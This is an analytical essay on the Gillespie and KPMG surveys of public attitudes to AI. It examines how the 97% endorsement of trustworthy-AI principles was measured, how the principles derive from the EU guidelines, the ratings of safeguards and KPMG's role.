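# Public endorsement of trustworthy AI principles in the Gillespie and KPMG surveys

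## Who ran the surveys, and where did their principles come from?

Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who studies trust in organisations, has led four surveys since 2020 on what the public thinks of artificial intelligence (AI). She began the series at the University of Queensland and has continued it at Melbourne Business School, with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG as partner and part funder. Respondents say whether they would rely on AI, whom they want to regulate it and how well they understand it. In 2020 and 2022 they also rated the importance of practices that the researchers grouped under eight principles for trustworthy AI, including data privacy, fairness and human oversight. The claim that 97% of people endorse such principles comes from the 2022 ratings. Interpreting that figure requires knowing who answered and which practices the researchers listed.

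### Four surveys in five years

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) reported the first survey, which covered only Australia. The team added the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada in 2021, according to the foreword to the University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The 2023 report summarises a third study, which covered 17 countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) extended the series to 47 countries. The 2025 survey included more than 48,000 people, according to *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, a report in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times.

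| Study | Fieldwork | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Australian study | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | Australia | 2,575 |
| 2021 five-country study | 2020 | Australia, Canada, Germany, UK, US | 6,054 |
| 2023 global study | 2022 | 17 countries | 17,193 |
| 2025 global study | November 2024 to January 2025 | 47 countries | over 48,000 |

The 2023 study describes opinion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. The 2025 study no longer includes the rating of principles.

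The team finds its respondents through online research panels, which are pools of people who have signed up with a survey company to fill in questionnaires, usually for a small reward. The company invites members until the sample has roughly the same mix of ages, genders and regions as the national population. For the Australian study, the benchmark was the national statistics bureau's data on gender, age and state. Lockey and colleagues also checked behaviour, which is less usual, and found that 43% of their respondents had downloaded COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app, compared with 44% in a separate national survey by the Australian National University.

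Matching on age makes sense. In the Australian study, 36% of people under 40 were willing to trust AI, compared with 23% of those aged 56 or over, so a sample with too many young people would have overstated trust. Experience with computer science made about as large a difference (38% with it, 25% without), but the team did not match on that. Panels have this weakness in general. They leave out people who are rarely online or who never answer surveys, and matching on age and region does not correct for this if those people think differently about AI from their neighbours who do answer. The problem is smaller for the result on principles, which was so lopsided that the missing people would have to be both numerous and very unusual to overturn it.

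There is also the matter of what a respondent has in mind on reading the word "AI". For part of the Australian questionnaire the researchers settled this by lot. Each respondent answered either about AI in general or about one of four use cases, and read a short description before starting:

- a healthcare system that compares a patient's data with existing databases and gives doctors recommendations on diagnosis and treatment
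- a human resources system that predicts and evaluates employees' performance, for managers who decide on hiring and promotion
- a policing system that predicts where crimes will happen and what types of offenders will commit them
- an investment system that recommends shares to trade.

Respondents were randomly assigned a description to read, so a difference between the groups' answers points to the use case rather than the kind of person answering. Some differences were large, with 49% supporting the healthcare system and 34% the human resources system. Where Lockey and colleagues found no meaningful difference, they pooled the groups, so a figure for "AI systems" can combine the views of people thinking about a doctor's diagnosis with those of people thinking about the police.

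### Trust and trustworthiness

In these surveys, trust in AI means a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or sharing data with it, because one expects it to work well. *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020) divides this expectation into three parts: ability (the system is accurate and fit for its purpose), integrity (it respects ethical principles, human rights and the law) and humanity (it does people some good, or at least no harm). The Australian study measured willingness with eight questions about relying on a system and giving it information, each answered on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

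Trustworthy AI is AI that deserves trust because it meets stated standards, whether or not anyone trusts it. Gillespie and colleagues mention a large technology firm that abandoned a recruitment system after it had learned to favour men for technical jobs. A woman who applied through such a system, expecting it to judge her fairly, would be trusting a system that was not trustworthy. If the firm had repaired the system and independent testers had confirmed that it treated men and women alike, it would be trustworthy, but a woman who had read about the earlier version might still distrust it and refuse to apply.

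A questionnaire can measure people's trust in a system, but somebody has to examine the system to find out whether it is trustworthy. The eight principles are standards for trustworthy AI, but the researchers asked how important each practice is "for you to trust AI systems". Respondents were therefore giving their opinion of the standards, not judging whether any real system met them.

### The European guidelines

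The team had many published standards to choose from when it wrote its first questionnaire. To show how widespread such documents had become, Lockey and colleagues cite *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), a review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. Jobin and her co-authors found 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies, and saw agreement forming around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and the practical meaning of the shared terms varied widely between them.

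Of these documents, the survey team worked mainly with the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. Lockey and colleagues call its contents the European Commission's principles, which is slightly inaccurate because an expert group wrote them. According to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, describes it as independent. Its 52 members came from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and universities, according to *EU ethics guidelines published*, a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. One member was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. The group published a draft in December 2018, received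 more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

The guidelines bind nobody. A developer can adopt them or ignore them, and the European Union passed its binding law on AI, the AI Act, only in 2024. The experts' starting point was that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and they turned this into seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

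1. *Human agency and oversight.* AI should help people to make informed decisions and support their fundamental rights, with humans able to oversee it.
2. *Technical robustness and safety.* Systems should be secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. *Privacy and data governance.* Developers should protect personal data, look after its quality and control who has access to it.
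4. *Transparency.* People should know that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can and cannot do, and how it reaches its decisions, in terms suited to them.
5. *Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.* Systems should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to all, and developers should involve the people affected.
6. *Societal and environmental well-being.* AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and be sustainable.
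7. *Accountability.* Someone should be responsible for a system and its outcomes, auditors should be able to assess it, and people should have a route to redress.

The experts also supplied a checklist for putting the requirements into practice. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019, and the experts issued a final version in July 2020. The Australian survey was already collecting responses by then, so only the guidelines and the trial checklist could have shaped its questions.

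### From seven requirements to eight principles

Lockey and colleagues also name the Australian government's AI ethics principles as a source. The table compares the short descriptions of the European requirements with those of the survey's principles. A point missing from a short description may still have appeared in one of the practices that respondents rated.

| European requirement | Survey principle | Main difference |
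|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human agency and oversight | Oversight by people with the right expertise stays; users' own informed decisions drop out |
| Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Testing and accuracy stay, data quality moves in, the fallback plan drops out |
| Privacy and data governance | Data privacy, security and governance | More concrete: no sharing of data without permission, and defences against attacks on the system |
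| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explanation and record-keeping stay; telling people that they face an AI drops out |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness, inclusion and non-discrimination | Little change |
| Accountability | Accountability and contestability | Redress becomes a chance to challenge an outcome before a human reviewer |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | No principle of its own |
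| None | Risk and impact mitigation | New as a separate principle |
| None | AI literacy | New as a separate principle |

The surveys kept six of the seven requirements under the same or nearly the same names. Some of the new wording seems to come from the Australian government's list, which has "transparency and explainability" as one principle and "contestability" as another, whereas the European experts included redress under accountability.

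The survey team's two additions also came from existing ideas in the European experts' work, which the team made into principles. Risk and impact mitigation means that an organisation assesses and reduces a system's possible harms before and during its use. The European experts gave preventing unintended harm as a reason for robustness, and in the full guidelines they recommend impact assessments under accountability. AI literacy means helping people understand AI, including when it is appropriate to use it. The experts wanted users to know enough to deal with AI systems in an informed way, and in their chapter on methods they call for basic AI literacy across society.

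The omission of societal and environmental well-being is harder to explain, because both of the team's named sources include it. It is one of the seven European requirements, and the Australian government's list has a principle on human, societal and environmental well-being. The team's principle of risk and impact mitigation partly covers it, since harm to society is a kind of harm. But avoiding harm is a weaker demand than bringing benefit, and none of the eight descriptions mentions energy use, sustainability or future generations. Leaving out sustainability was common, as Jobin and her co-authors had found it in only 14 of their 84 documents. Still, the survey results don't show public endorsement of the full European list.

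*Achieving Trustworthy AI* gives some idea of how the eight principles developed. Gillespie and Curtis wrote it with three KPMG staff, drawing on interviews with 18 people, many of them from KPMG, and published it in November 2020, a month after the Australian results. It is a guide for organisations, with a six-part model covering organisational alignment, data, algorithms, security, legal and ethics. The ethics part includes an item called "Do no harm", which repeats the survey's description of risk and impact mitigation almost word for word. The item on contestability likewise matches the survey's sentence about challenging an outcome through "a fair and accessible human review process". It is unclear from the dates which text came first, but the same people were plainly using shared material for both the guide and the survey.

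That would explain why the list consists mostly of things an organisation can do to a system it runs, such as testing, securing, documenting and reviewing it. It may also help explain the omission, though this is a guess. The guide does include an item on "shared benefits" for customers, employees, end users and others, but the survey has no separate principle for this either.

### From principle to question

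Respondents rated practices, which are concrete actions that put a principle into effect, rather than the principles themselves. The researchers then grouped the ratings by principle. For example, the European experts wrote that AI systems should be transparent and that "traceability mechanisms" can help, which is too abstract to put to a member of the public. In the survey, this idea became the practice of developers keeping an audit trail of the method and datasets they used to build the system. Respondents in the Australian study rated how important such a practice was to their trust on a seven-point scale, from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The researchers grouped these ratings with those for related practices under transparency and explainability.

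The European experts consider an audit trail useful because an expert can follow it to find out what went wrong. But few members of the public will ever read one, so a high rating from them probably means they want somebody to be able to check.

The number of practices fell from one study to the next, while the number of principles stayed at eight. Australians rated 40 practices in 2020, an average of five per principle. The five-country study had 33, or about four per principle, and the 2023 global study had 16, or two per principle. A shorter questionnaire can help because people faced with 40 similar items may start to give the same answer to all of them. But with only two practices per principle, a principle's score depends a good deal on which two the researchers keep. Data privacy could mean that a company does not pass on your data without permission, or that it has defences against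 attacks on its AI system, and there is no reason to expect people to rate both the same. A change in a principle's score between the 2020 and 2022 data may therefore come from the shorter list as well as from a change in opinion.

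## How many people endorsed the principles, and what does "97%" count?

The researchers asked the same question about every practice on their list: "How important are the following [...] for you to trust AI systems?" In 2020 respondents chose from seven answers, with "moderately important" in the middle. In their Australian report, Lockey and colleagues counted the bottom three answers as low importance, the middle one as moderate and the top three as high. By 2022 the team had cut the scale to five answers, of which the top two count as high.

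The 97% combines the 74% of people in the 2022 data who rated the principles as highly important with the 23% who rated them as moderately important. The other 3% rated them as low in importance. The 95% figure from the 2021 five-country study combines the same two ratings, using data from 2020. High ratings averaged about 76% across the principles in that study, so moderate ratings must account for the other 19 points or so.

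The team has not always described the 97% figure accurately. In the executive summary of the 2023 global study, Gillespie and colleagues write that 97% "strongly endorse" the principles, although nearly a quarter of those people (23 of the 97) chose the middle answer. On the study's project page, they write that 97% view the principles as "important for trust", which is closer but omits the word "moderately". "Strongly endorse" would fairly describe the 74%. More accurately, 97% of people across 17 countries in 2022 rated the principles at least moderately important for trusting AI.

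Two Australian results are easy to confuse with these headline figures. In 2020, 97% of Australians rated AI literacy at least moderately important (84% high and 13% moderate), but this figure covers one principle in one country. In 2022, 95% of Australians endorsed the principles as a whole, which happens to match the five-country figure from 2020.

### Ratings by principle

The table gives only the percentage of high ratings. The Australia column comes from the 2020 Australian study, and the five-country column also includes Australia.

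| Principle | Five countries, 2020 | 17 countries, 2022 | Australia, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy, security and governance | 80 | 81 | 90 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 79 | 78 | 91 |
| Transparency and explainability | 78 | 75 | 85 or 86 |
| Human agency and oversight | 76 | 72 | 89 |
| Accountability and contestability | 76 | 73 | 85 or 86 |
| Fairness, inclusion and non-discrimination | 76 | 72 | 85 or 86 |
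| Risk and impact mitigation | 73 | 74 | 83 |
| AI literacy | 73 | 70 | 84 |

The gap between the most and least endorsed principles was 7 percentage points in the five countries, 8 in Australia and 11 in the 17 countries. Because the scores are so close, a small change in a principle's score can change its rank a lot. Risk and impact mitigation, for example, tied for last in 2020 and came fourth in 2022, after its score rose by one point.

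The order at the top is also less settled than the team's summaries suggest. Data privacy leads in both of the larger studies, but Australians in 2020 put technical robustness ahead of it by one point. A one-point difference in a sample of 2,575 people could easily be chance. It is safer to say that privacy and technical robustness were the two highest-rated principles in each of the three columns, and that AI literacy was always at or near the bottom. AI literacy was only slightly less popular than the rest, though, and 70% of people still rated it highly in 2022.

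The eight high-importance ratings for 2022 average 74.4%, and the headline figure for high importance is 74%. This suggests that the headline figures are averages across the principles. If so, the 97% means that, on average, 97% of people endorsed each principle.

### Endorsing each principle and endorsing all eight

The percentages for separate principles don't establish that 95% or 97% of people endorse the whole list, because the few people who rate one principle low may not be the same people who rate another low. The headlines can be read as making that broader claim.

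If 95% of people endorse each of the eight principles, the share who endorse all eight could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It is 95% if the same 5% reject every principle. It is 60% if a different 5% reject each one, because 8 × 5 = 40% of people then reject at least one. If rejecting one principle made a person no more or less likely to reject another, the share would be 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 66%.

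The same calculation for 2022, when 97% endorsed each principle, gives a range from 76% to 97%. In the Australian study, 2% or 3% of people rated each principle low. Those percentages add up to 20% across the principles, so at least about 80% of Australians must have endorsed the whole list.

The true figures are probably near the top of these ranges, because someone who rates audit trails as unimportant may well be uninterested in AI or impatient with the questionnaire, and so likely to rate the other practices low too. But that is a guess, and only a count of individual respondents could confirm it. Either way, a large majority endorsed all eight principles. The error would matter more for a company or government that wanted to say that hardly anyone objects to any part of its list, because the separate percentages are consistent with a sizeable minority objecting to at least one part.

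A similar problem arises within each principle. In 2022, each principle's score was based on two practices, and a respondent could consider one vital and the other pointless. If the team averaged the two ratings, that respondent would score in the middle of the scale and count as endorsing the principle.

### Ratings by country and use case

In the executive summary, Gillespie and colleagues put endorsement at 96% to 99% across the 17 countries. In their separate country findings, however, they report 95% for Australia, so the range should start at 95%. They also report 99% for China, 98% for Brazil, Estonia and Finland, and 96% for France and Canada.

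High ratings ranged from 85% in South Africa to 57% in Japan. This 28-point gap is more than twice the largest gap between principles. The gap between the two countries almost disappears when moderate ratings are included, and the executive summary presents both as countries where almost everybody endorses the principles. If Japan's endorsement lies within the summary's range, about 40% of Japanese respondents gave moderate ratings, compared with between 11% and 14% of South Africans.

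Some of this gap may come from how people use rating scales. People in some countries choose the middle of a scale more readily than people in others, whatever the subject. A survey that asks everyone to rate everything on the same scale can't easily separate that habit from a real difference in opinion. These numbers alone aren't enough to conclude that the Japanese care less about data privacy than South Africans do.

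The main text of the executive summary also ranks data privacy as the most important principle in all countries, but the body of the full report ranks it second in China. The error is small, since a principle can lose first place by a point or less, but it matters because people tend to repeat claims like "first in every country" and China is the survey's second most populous country.

People also endorsed the principles across different uses of AI. The 2022 survey asked about AI in general and about four uses: healthcare, human resources, public safety and security, and recommender systems, which choose news, social media posts or products for each user. People trusted AI most in healthcare and least in human resources, yet they expected high standards for all four uses. They may want the same protections everywhere, perhaps because recommender systems also collect personal data. They may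 equally have been thinking of AI in general by the time they reached these questions, rather than the use they had read about.

### Comparing 2020 with 2022

The two surveys are not good evidence of a change in opinion, because the team changed the answer scale, the list of practices and the set of countries between them. The headline figure for support rose from 95% to 97%, while the share of high ratings fell by one to four points for six of the eight principles.

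The seven-point scale had three answers above the middle, while the five-point scale had only two. Someone who considered an audit trail a bit more than moderately important could choose "high importance", the mildest of the three, on the seven-point scale. On the five-point scale, the same person might find the milder of the two answers too strong and choose the middle one. Their rating would then change from high to moderate even though their opinion had not.

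The shorter scale also slightly changed the share of answers that counted as a high rating or as endorsement. High ratings were three of the seven answers in 2020 (43%) and two of the five in 2022 (40%). Endorsement was four of seven (57%) and then three of five (60%). A respondent who answered at random would therefore have given fewer high ratings in 2022 but endorsed more practices, and the published results moved in the same directions. Real respondents don't answer at random, so this can explain at most part of the movement.

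The shorter list of practices and the change of countries could also have affected the scores. The 2020 figures cover five Western countries, while the 2022 figures add twelve others, including South Africa and Japan, which were at opposite extremes in how often people gave high ratings.

Australia took part both times, so the mix of countries can't explain the change in its results, which was the largest. The share of Australians giving high ratings fell from 94% in 2020 to 77% in 2022. Australia's 2020 figure was well above those of the other four countries, even though its questionnaire used the same wording and seven-point scale as the five-country study. The only difference was that the Australian questionnaire had a longer list of practices, with 40 in total.

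The 94% also can't be an average of the high ratings in the chart that Lockey and colleagues published in 2020, which run from 83% to 91% and average about 87%. The team may have calculated the later figure differently, for instance by averaging each person's ratings and then counting the people whose average was high. That method would fully count a person who rated most practices very high and a few moderate. If the 77% is an average across principles, as the 74% for all countries seems to be, it is fairer to compare it with the 87%, which shrinks the fall from 17 points to about 10.

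Most of the high ratings lost among Australians seem to have become moderate ones, not low ones. Endorsement of each principle was 97% or 98% in 2020, and overall endorsement was 95% in 2022. The change of scale would produce this shift from high to moderate ratings.

Some evidence suggests, however, that the scale is not the whole explanation. Elsewhere in the 2020 questionnaire, Australians rated on a five-point scale how important it was for companies and governments to manage twelve problems with AI, such as cyber attacks and biased hiring. Between 90% and 97% chose one of the top two answers for each problem. So a five-point scale does not by itself stop Australians from choosing the top answers, although it is easier to demand that somebody else manage a problem than to say that your own trust depends on an audit trail.

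Gillespie and colleagues do not seem to treat the ratings as a trend either. Their project page lists how attitudes in the five original countries developed after 2020: trust in AI and awareness of it rose, while confidence in the organisations that develop and govern it stayed the same. The list does not include the ratings of the principles.

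## What do people expect of organisations that use AI?

Besides asking how important the principles are, Gillespie's team has asked respondents whether each of a few assurance mechanisms would make a difference to them. These mechanisms are visible safeguards that signal responsible use of AI, such as regular checks on a system's accuracy.

In 2020, Gillespie and colleagues asked whether each safeguard would make people more willing to use AI, and 57% to 66% agreed, depending on the safeguard. From 2022, they asked instead about willingness to trust an AI system. That year 75% agreed on average, with accuracy monitoring highest (80%) and ethics certification lowest (68%). In the 2025 global study, the figure was 83% across 47 countries.

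These numbers do not show a single upward trend from 2020. Using AI is different from trusting it, since an employee may use a system every day because their employer requires it. The safeguards and countries in the surveys also changed.

The 83% appears to be an average, like the 97% for the principles, since the scores for the eight safeguards in the 2025 study average 82.6%. It also includes people who only "somewhat" agreed.

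The 2025 report doesn't include ratings of the eight principles, so it can't be used to update the 97% figure from 2022. The team may have dropped the ratings because an item that nearly everyone endorses provides little information. But the safeguards have a similar problem, since seven of their eight scores are within four points of each other.

### Which principles do the safeguards cover?

The last column of this table matches each safeguard in the 2025 study to the closest of the eight principles, judging by the wording.

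| Safeguard | More willing to trust AI (%) | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|
| A right to opt out of having one's data used | 86 | Data privacy, security and governance |
| Monitoring of accuracy and reliability | 84 | Technical robustness and safety |
| Training for employees in safe and responsible use | 84 | AI literacy |
| Human power to correct, override or challenge the output | 84 | Human agency and oversight |
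| Laws, regulations or policies on responsible use | 84 | None in particular |
| Adherence to international AI standards | 83 | None in particular |
| Clear accountability if something goes wrong | 82 | Accountability and contestability |
| Assurance by an independent third party | 74 | None in particular |

Five principles have a corresponding safeguard, although the match for AI literacy is loose. The principle is about helping people in general understand AI, while the safeguard is about training the staff who operate it.

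None of the safeguards specifically covers fairness, transparency or risk mitigation. A law or an international standard might require all three, but respondents can like the idea of standards without knowing what they contain. A company therefore can't cite the 83% as evidence that people want it to test its hiring system for bias or explain the system's decisions.

People are not indifferent to transparency, even though the list of safeguards includes none for it. Elsewhere in the 2025 survey, 86% agreed that news and social media companies need to ensure people can detect AI-generated content. In a separate survey by the polling company Ipsos, summarised in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 79% said that companies that use AI should have to disclose it. The Gillespie and KPMG survey doesn't include disclosure in its list of safeguards or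 its principle of transparency.

Independent assurance came last by eight points. Ethics certification had come last in 2022, and both rely on a third party to vouch for the system. People may distrust the third party, or they may not know what it means to "assure" an AI system. A general dislike of outside checks is unlikely to be the reason, because international standards also come from outside the organisation and scored 83%.

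Agreement ranged from 69% in Japan to 89% in Türkiye and Nigeria. Japan also had the fewest high ratings for the principles in 2022, which is consistent with the suspicion that Japanese respondents are less likely to use the top of a scale.

It costs a respondent nothing to agree with all eight safeguards. On human oversight, the team also asked employees a harder question, in which they had to choose one way of dividing managers' decisions, such as those on hiring, promotions and pay, between people and AI:

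- 14% chose humans alone
- 45% chose 75% human and 25% AI
- 29% chose an even split
- 10% chose 25% human and 75% AI
- 2% chose AI alone.

Although 88% wanted humans to have at least half the say, only 14% wanted to exclude AI entirely. These answers are better evidence of what people expect than the finding that 84% welcomed human intervention, because choosing more human control meant accepting less AI.

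### Did demand for safeguards grow after 2022?

Gillespie and colleagues also report that, across the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who would be more likely to trust AI with safeguards in place rose from 72% to 80%. The increase was significant in every country. They suggest that people need more reassurance because concern about AI has grown.

The team originally published a 2022 figure of 75%, which they later revised to 72% for comparison with 2024. Some questions had changed by 2024, so the researchers recalculated their combined scores from the items that were the same or similar in both surveys. They also kept only the answers about AI in general, healthcare and human resources, the use cases common to both years. These choices were a sensible way to make the surveys comparable, but they lowered the 2022 figure by three points, which is large compared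 with the reported rise of eight points.

The report's appendix lists each country's average score on a seven-point scale. Brazil's score falls from 5.9 to 5.6, although the text says it rose along with every other country's. The two numbers may have been swapped by mistake, but this is a guess.

A second problem is that the report gives the overall average as 5.0 in 2022 and 5.6 in 2024, a rise of 0.6, although no country in the table rose by more than 0.5. An average can't rise by more than the largest rise among its parts. The 17 country scores for 2022 average 5.3. Weighting by sample size would barely change that, since each country had about 1,000 respondents, and neither would swapping Brazil's two scores. Averaging the country scores does reproduce the printed overall figures for 2024 and for reliance and trustworthiness in 2022, so the 5.0 is probably a misprint or left over from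 another calculation.

If the starting point is 5.3, the rise is about 0.3 points, half of what the report implies. Scores still increased, since 16 of the 17 countries went up by 0.2 to 0.5. The percentages may also be correct, since the error could affect only the averages. But the report gives percentages for only a few countries, so readers can't check the rise from 72% to 80% in the same way.

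The team attributes the rise to growing concern about AI, but this fits the country figures poorly. Concern about risks grew most in Germany and the Netherlands, but their scores for safeguards rose by 0.3, no more than the average. In China, worry about AI fell slightly and concern about its risks was roughly flat, yet the score for safeguards rose by 0.2. Something else must explain the rise at least in China, and it could be the change in the list of safeguards or greater familiarity with AI after two years of ChatGPT. The team surveyed different people each time and cautions that the comparisons indicate only broad trends.

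### Do people think organisations meet these expectations?

People are more confident that AI works than that it is safe. In the 2025 study, 65% thought AI systems were technically able to give accurate output and a helpful service, while 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, the team's own summary, this pattern holds in all 47 countries. It appears in both Finland and Egypt, which are near opposite ends of the scale for trust. Half of Finns thought AI systems provided a helpful service and a third thought they were safe and secure to use, compared with 83% and 72% of Egyptians.

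The gap matters for organisations because several of the safeguards address safety and ethics. A company that only makes its system more accurate would improve what people already trust most.

#### Laws and regulators

Regulation is a safeguard that organisations can't supply alone, and 70% of people believe AI needs it. Asked who should regulate AI, 76% supported international law, 71% a joint effort by industry, government and regulators, 69% the government or existing regulators, 65% the industry itself and 64% a dedicated AI regulator. People could support all five options, and many must have supported several, so the answers are little guide to which one they would choose.

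The survey measured views of existing rules by combining responses to four statements, such as that current law helps to make the use of AI safe. Across the 47 countries, an average of 43% agreed, 38% disagreed and 19% were neutral, so slightly more people were satisfied than dissatisfied. Melbourne Business School nevertheless concludes that regulation is "falling short of public expectations". This conclusion is much better supported in some of the richer countries, such as New Zealand, where 58% disagreed and only 23% agreed. In India, by contrast, 73% agreed.

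Some 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, so the 43% is better understood as a general sense of being protected than as a judgement of particular laws. Gillespie and colleagues also found no difference between countries under the EU's AI Act and other advanced economies, either in awareness of the rules or in how adequate people thought they were. They point out that their fieldwork ended before the Act's first obligations took effect on 2 February 2025.

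Respondents were most confident in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. They were least confident in governments, with 58% of people in advanced economies and 65% in emerging ones reporting at least moderate confidence. The question was about governments as users of AI, so the result doesn't contradict the wish for governments to regulate it.

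#### What employees report

Employees can sometimes see whether a safeguard exists, so their answers are better evidence of what organisations actually do than the general public's. The figures are the percentages of employees in organisations that actively use AI who at least somewhat agreed that their employer had each of several governance measures.

| Measure | Advanced economies (%) | Emerging economies (%) |
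|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security measures | 62 | 75 |
| People accountable for overseeing AI use | 55 | 72 |
| Regular monitoring of AI systems | 52 | 71 |
| Telling people when AI makes or informs decisions about them | 50 | 67 |
| Policies and practices on responsible use | 50 | 65 |

In advanced economies, only about half of these employees say their employer regularly monitors its AI systems, while 84% of the public say monitoring would make them more willing to trust AI. The two figures can't be meaningfully subtracted, because they come from different groups answering different questions, but they do suggest that a safeguard most people want is far from universal.

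Actual practice could be better or worse than employees report. A company may monitor its systems without telling most of its staff. But Gillespie and colleagues cite the 2024 Responsible AI Index, in which most executives believed their AI systems followed responsible principles, though fewer than a third had put responsible practices in place.

Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a short notice about the 2025 results, repeats the claim that nearly half of organisations may lack proper support and governance for the AI they use. The original claim covers only advanced economies and infers a share of organisations from a share of employees. That inference is unreliable because large firms contribute more employees and two people at the same firm may disagree.

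The results are weaker for generative AI, which produces text or images. According to Jersey Finance, only 40% of employees say their workplace has a policy or guidance on using it. Employees don't always follow these policies either. Gillespie and colleagues found that breaches of policy, such as uploading customer data to a public tool, were most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). Some of this difference is expected, because employees can't break a rule that doesn't exist, and some employers may have written their rules after an incident. Even so, people who welcome "policies on responsible use" presumably expect employees to follow them.

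Between 2022 and 2024, employees' views of their employers' support for responsible AI use worsened in nine of the 17 countries. The largest fall was in Finland, from 52% to 41%. Finland was also among the countries where the importance people placed on safeguards rose most.

### KPMG's interest in the answers

KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2025 study. Gillespie and colleagues state in the university's record of the study that the university team conducted and reported the research independently. According to the published report, Gillespie and her colleague Steve Lockey led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. They took advice from a group that included at least three senior KPMG staff, one of whom is Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader.

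KPMG's website gives the firm a larger role in the series, saying that KPMG Australia "led" the 2023 global study in collaboration with the University of Queensland. This may just be marketing, but "led" is an odd word for a sponsor of independent research to use.

KPMG stands to gain business from a finding that the public wants more AI safeguards, because companies hire accounting and consulting firms to review their systems, write policies and train staff. The 2025 report advises organisations to build trust by investing in safeguards of this kind.

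There is no sign that KPMG's commercial interest distorted the answers. Independent third-party assurance is the safeguard closest to KPMG's auditing business, yet the team published a chart that ranked it last. The Ipsos survey also found that a large majority supported a requirement for companies that use AI, so high agreement isn't unique to the KPMG surveys.

Any influence is more likely to be in the choice of questions. All eight safeguards are things an organisation can add while still using AI. None of them keeps AI out of an area such as hiring, or gives people a right to have a person decide their case from the start. Even the most popular safeguard, the right to opt out, covers only a person's data.

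## Does calling a principle important show that it would earn trust?

In the 2023 global study, Gillespie's team inferred that public endorsement of the eight principles gives organisations a "blueprint" for earning trust. The importance ratings alone are not enough to support this inference. Suppose a bank starts to keep an audit trail for the AI system that decides on its loans. The bank will gain trust only if customers hear about the audit trail, believe that it exists and become more willing to rely on the system because of it. A customer who rates audit trails as important may have assumed that the bank already kept one, so hearing about it would not increase her trust. Or she may distrust the bank too much to believe that the audit trail exists.

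The survey asked how important each principle was for trust, so each answer is a sort of prediction about what would affect the respondent's trust. People can be wrong about that, and their ratings alone can't show whether they are.

### When people can't have everything

Respondents rated each practice separately and could call all of them extremely important, so the ratings are a poor guide to which practices they would prioritize.

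Developers often have to prioritize one principle over another. *Artificial intelligence ethics by design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether its hiring algorithm discriminates against minorities. To find out, the company has to collect data on applicants' ethnicity, which may violate their privacy. Explainability can also conflict with accuracy, because highly accurate systems tend to be too complex for a layperson to follow.

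Kieslich and colleagues expected separate questions to produce "high scores across the board", so they asked Germans to judge whole systems. In March 2021 they surveyed 1,204 members of an online panel about AI that helps a tax authority to detect fraud. Each person saw eight versions of the system and rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one. Green ticks and red crosses showed which of seven features a version had:

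- an understandable explanation for anyone it flags
- no systematic discrimination
- up-to-date protection against hackers
- a tax authority that takes full responsibility for false accusations
- almost no errors
- no use of the data for other purposes
- no human supervision.

The last feature is the opposite of human oversight. The researchers included it because people might prefer a machine to a biased or corrupt official. They used conjoint analysis, varying the ticks systematically to calculate how many points each feature added to a person's rating.

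On average, accountability added the most (0.80 points), followed by fairness, security and privacy (0.66 each), accuracy (0.64) and explanation (0.57). The absence of human supervision added 0.32. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that Germans consider the principles about equally important overall, but they also found five groups with quite different preferences:

- *Ethically Concerned* (31%) wanted every feature.
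- *Indifferent* (24%) gave middling ratings whatever the features.
- *Safety Concerned* (15%) wanted privacy, security and accountability.
- *Fairness Concerned* (15%) wanted fairness, accuracy and accountability.
- *Human in the Loop* (14%) cared mainly about keeping human supervision.

The exact group sizes depend on how many groups the researchers chose, since the data fitted eleven as well as five. But the groups' preferences differ greatly. A system that was secure, private and accountable, but had none of the other features, scored 4.68 with the Safety Concerned and only 2.42 with the Fairness Concerned. For a system that was fair, accurate and accountable, the scores were 3.02 and 4.52. If the researchers had asked about each principle separately, both groups could have rated them all highly.

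The finding that all seven features matter about equally is weaker than it looks. One of the eight versions had all seven ticks, and the others had three each. The Ethically Concerned gave the full version 6.34 on average and each of the others about 2. Anyone who answers like this will appear to value all seven features about equally, because only the complete set earns a high score. Taken literally, this group's results imply a rating of about −1 for a system with no ticks, on a scale that starts at 1. Some of these people may simply have liked the card without a red cross, even though one of its ticks stood for "no human supervision". The full version also let respondents avoid the trade-offs the study was meant to force on them.

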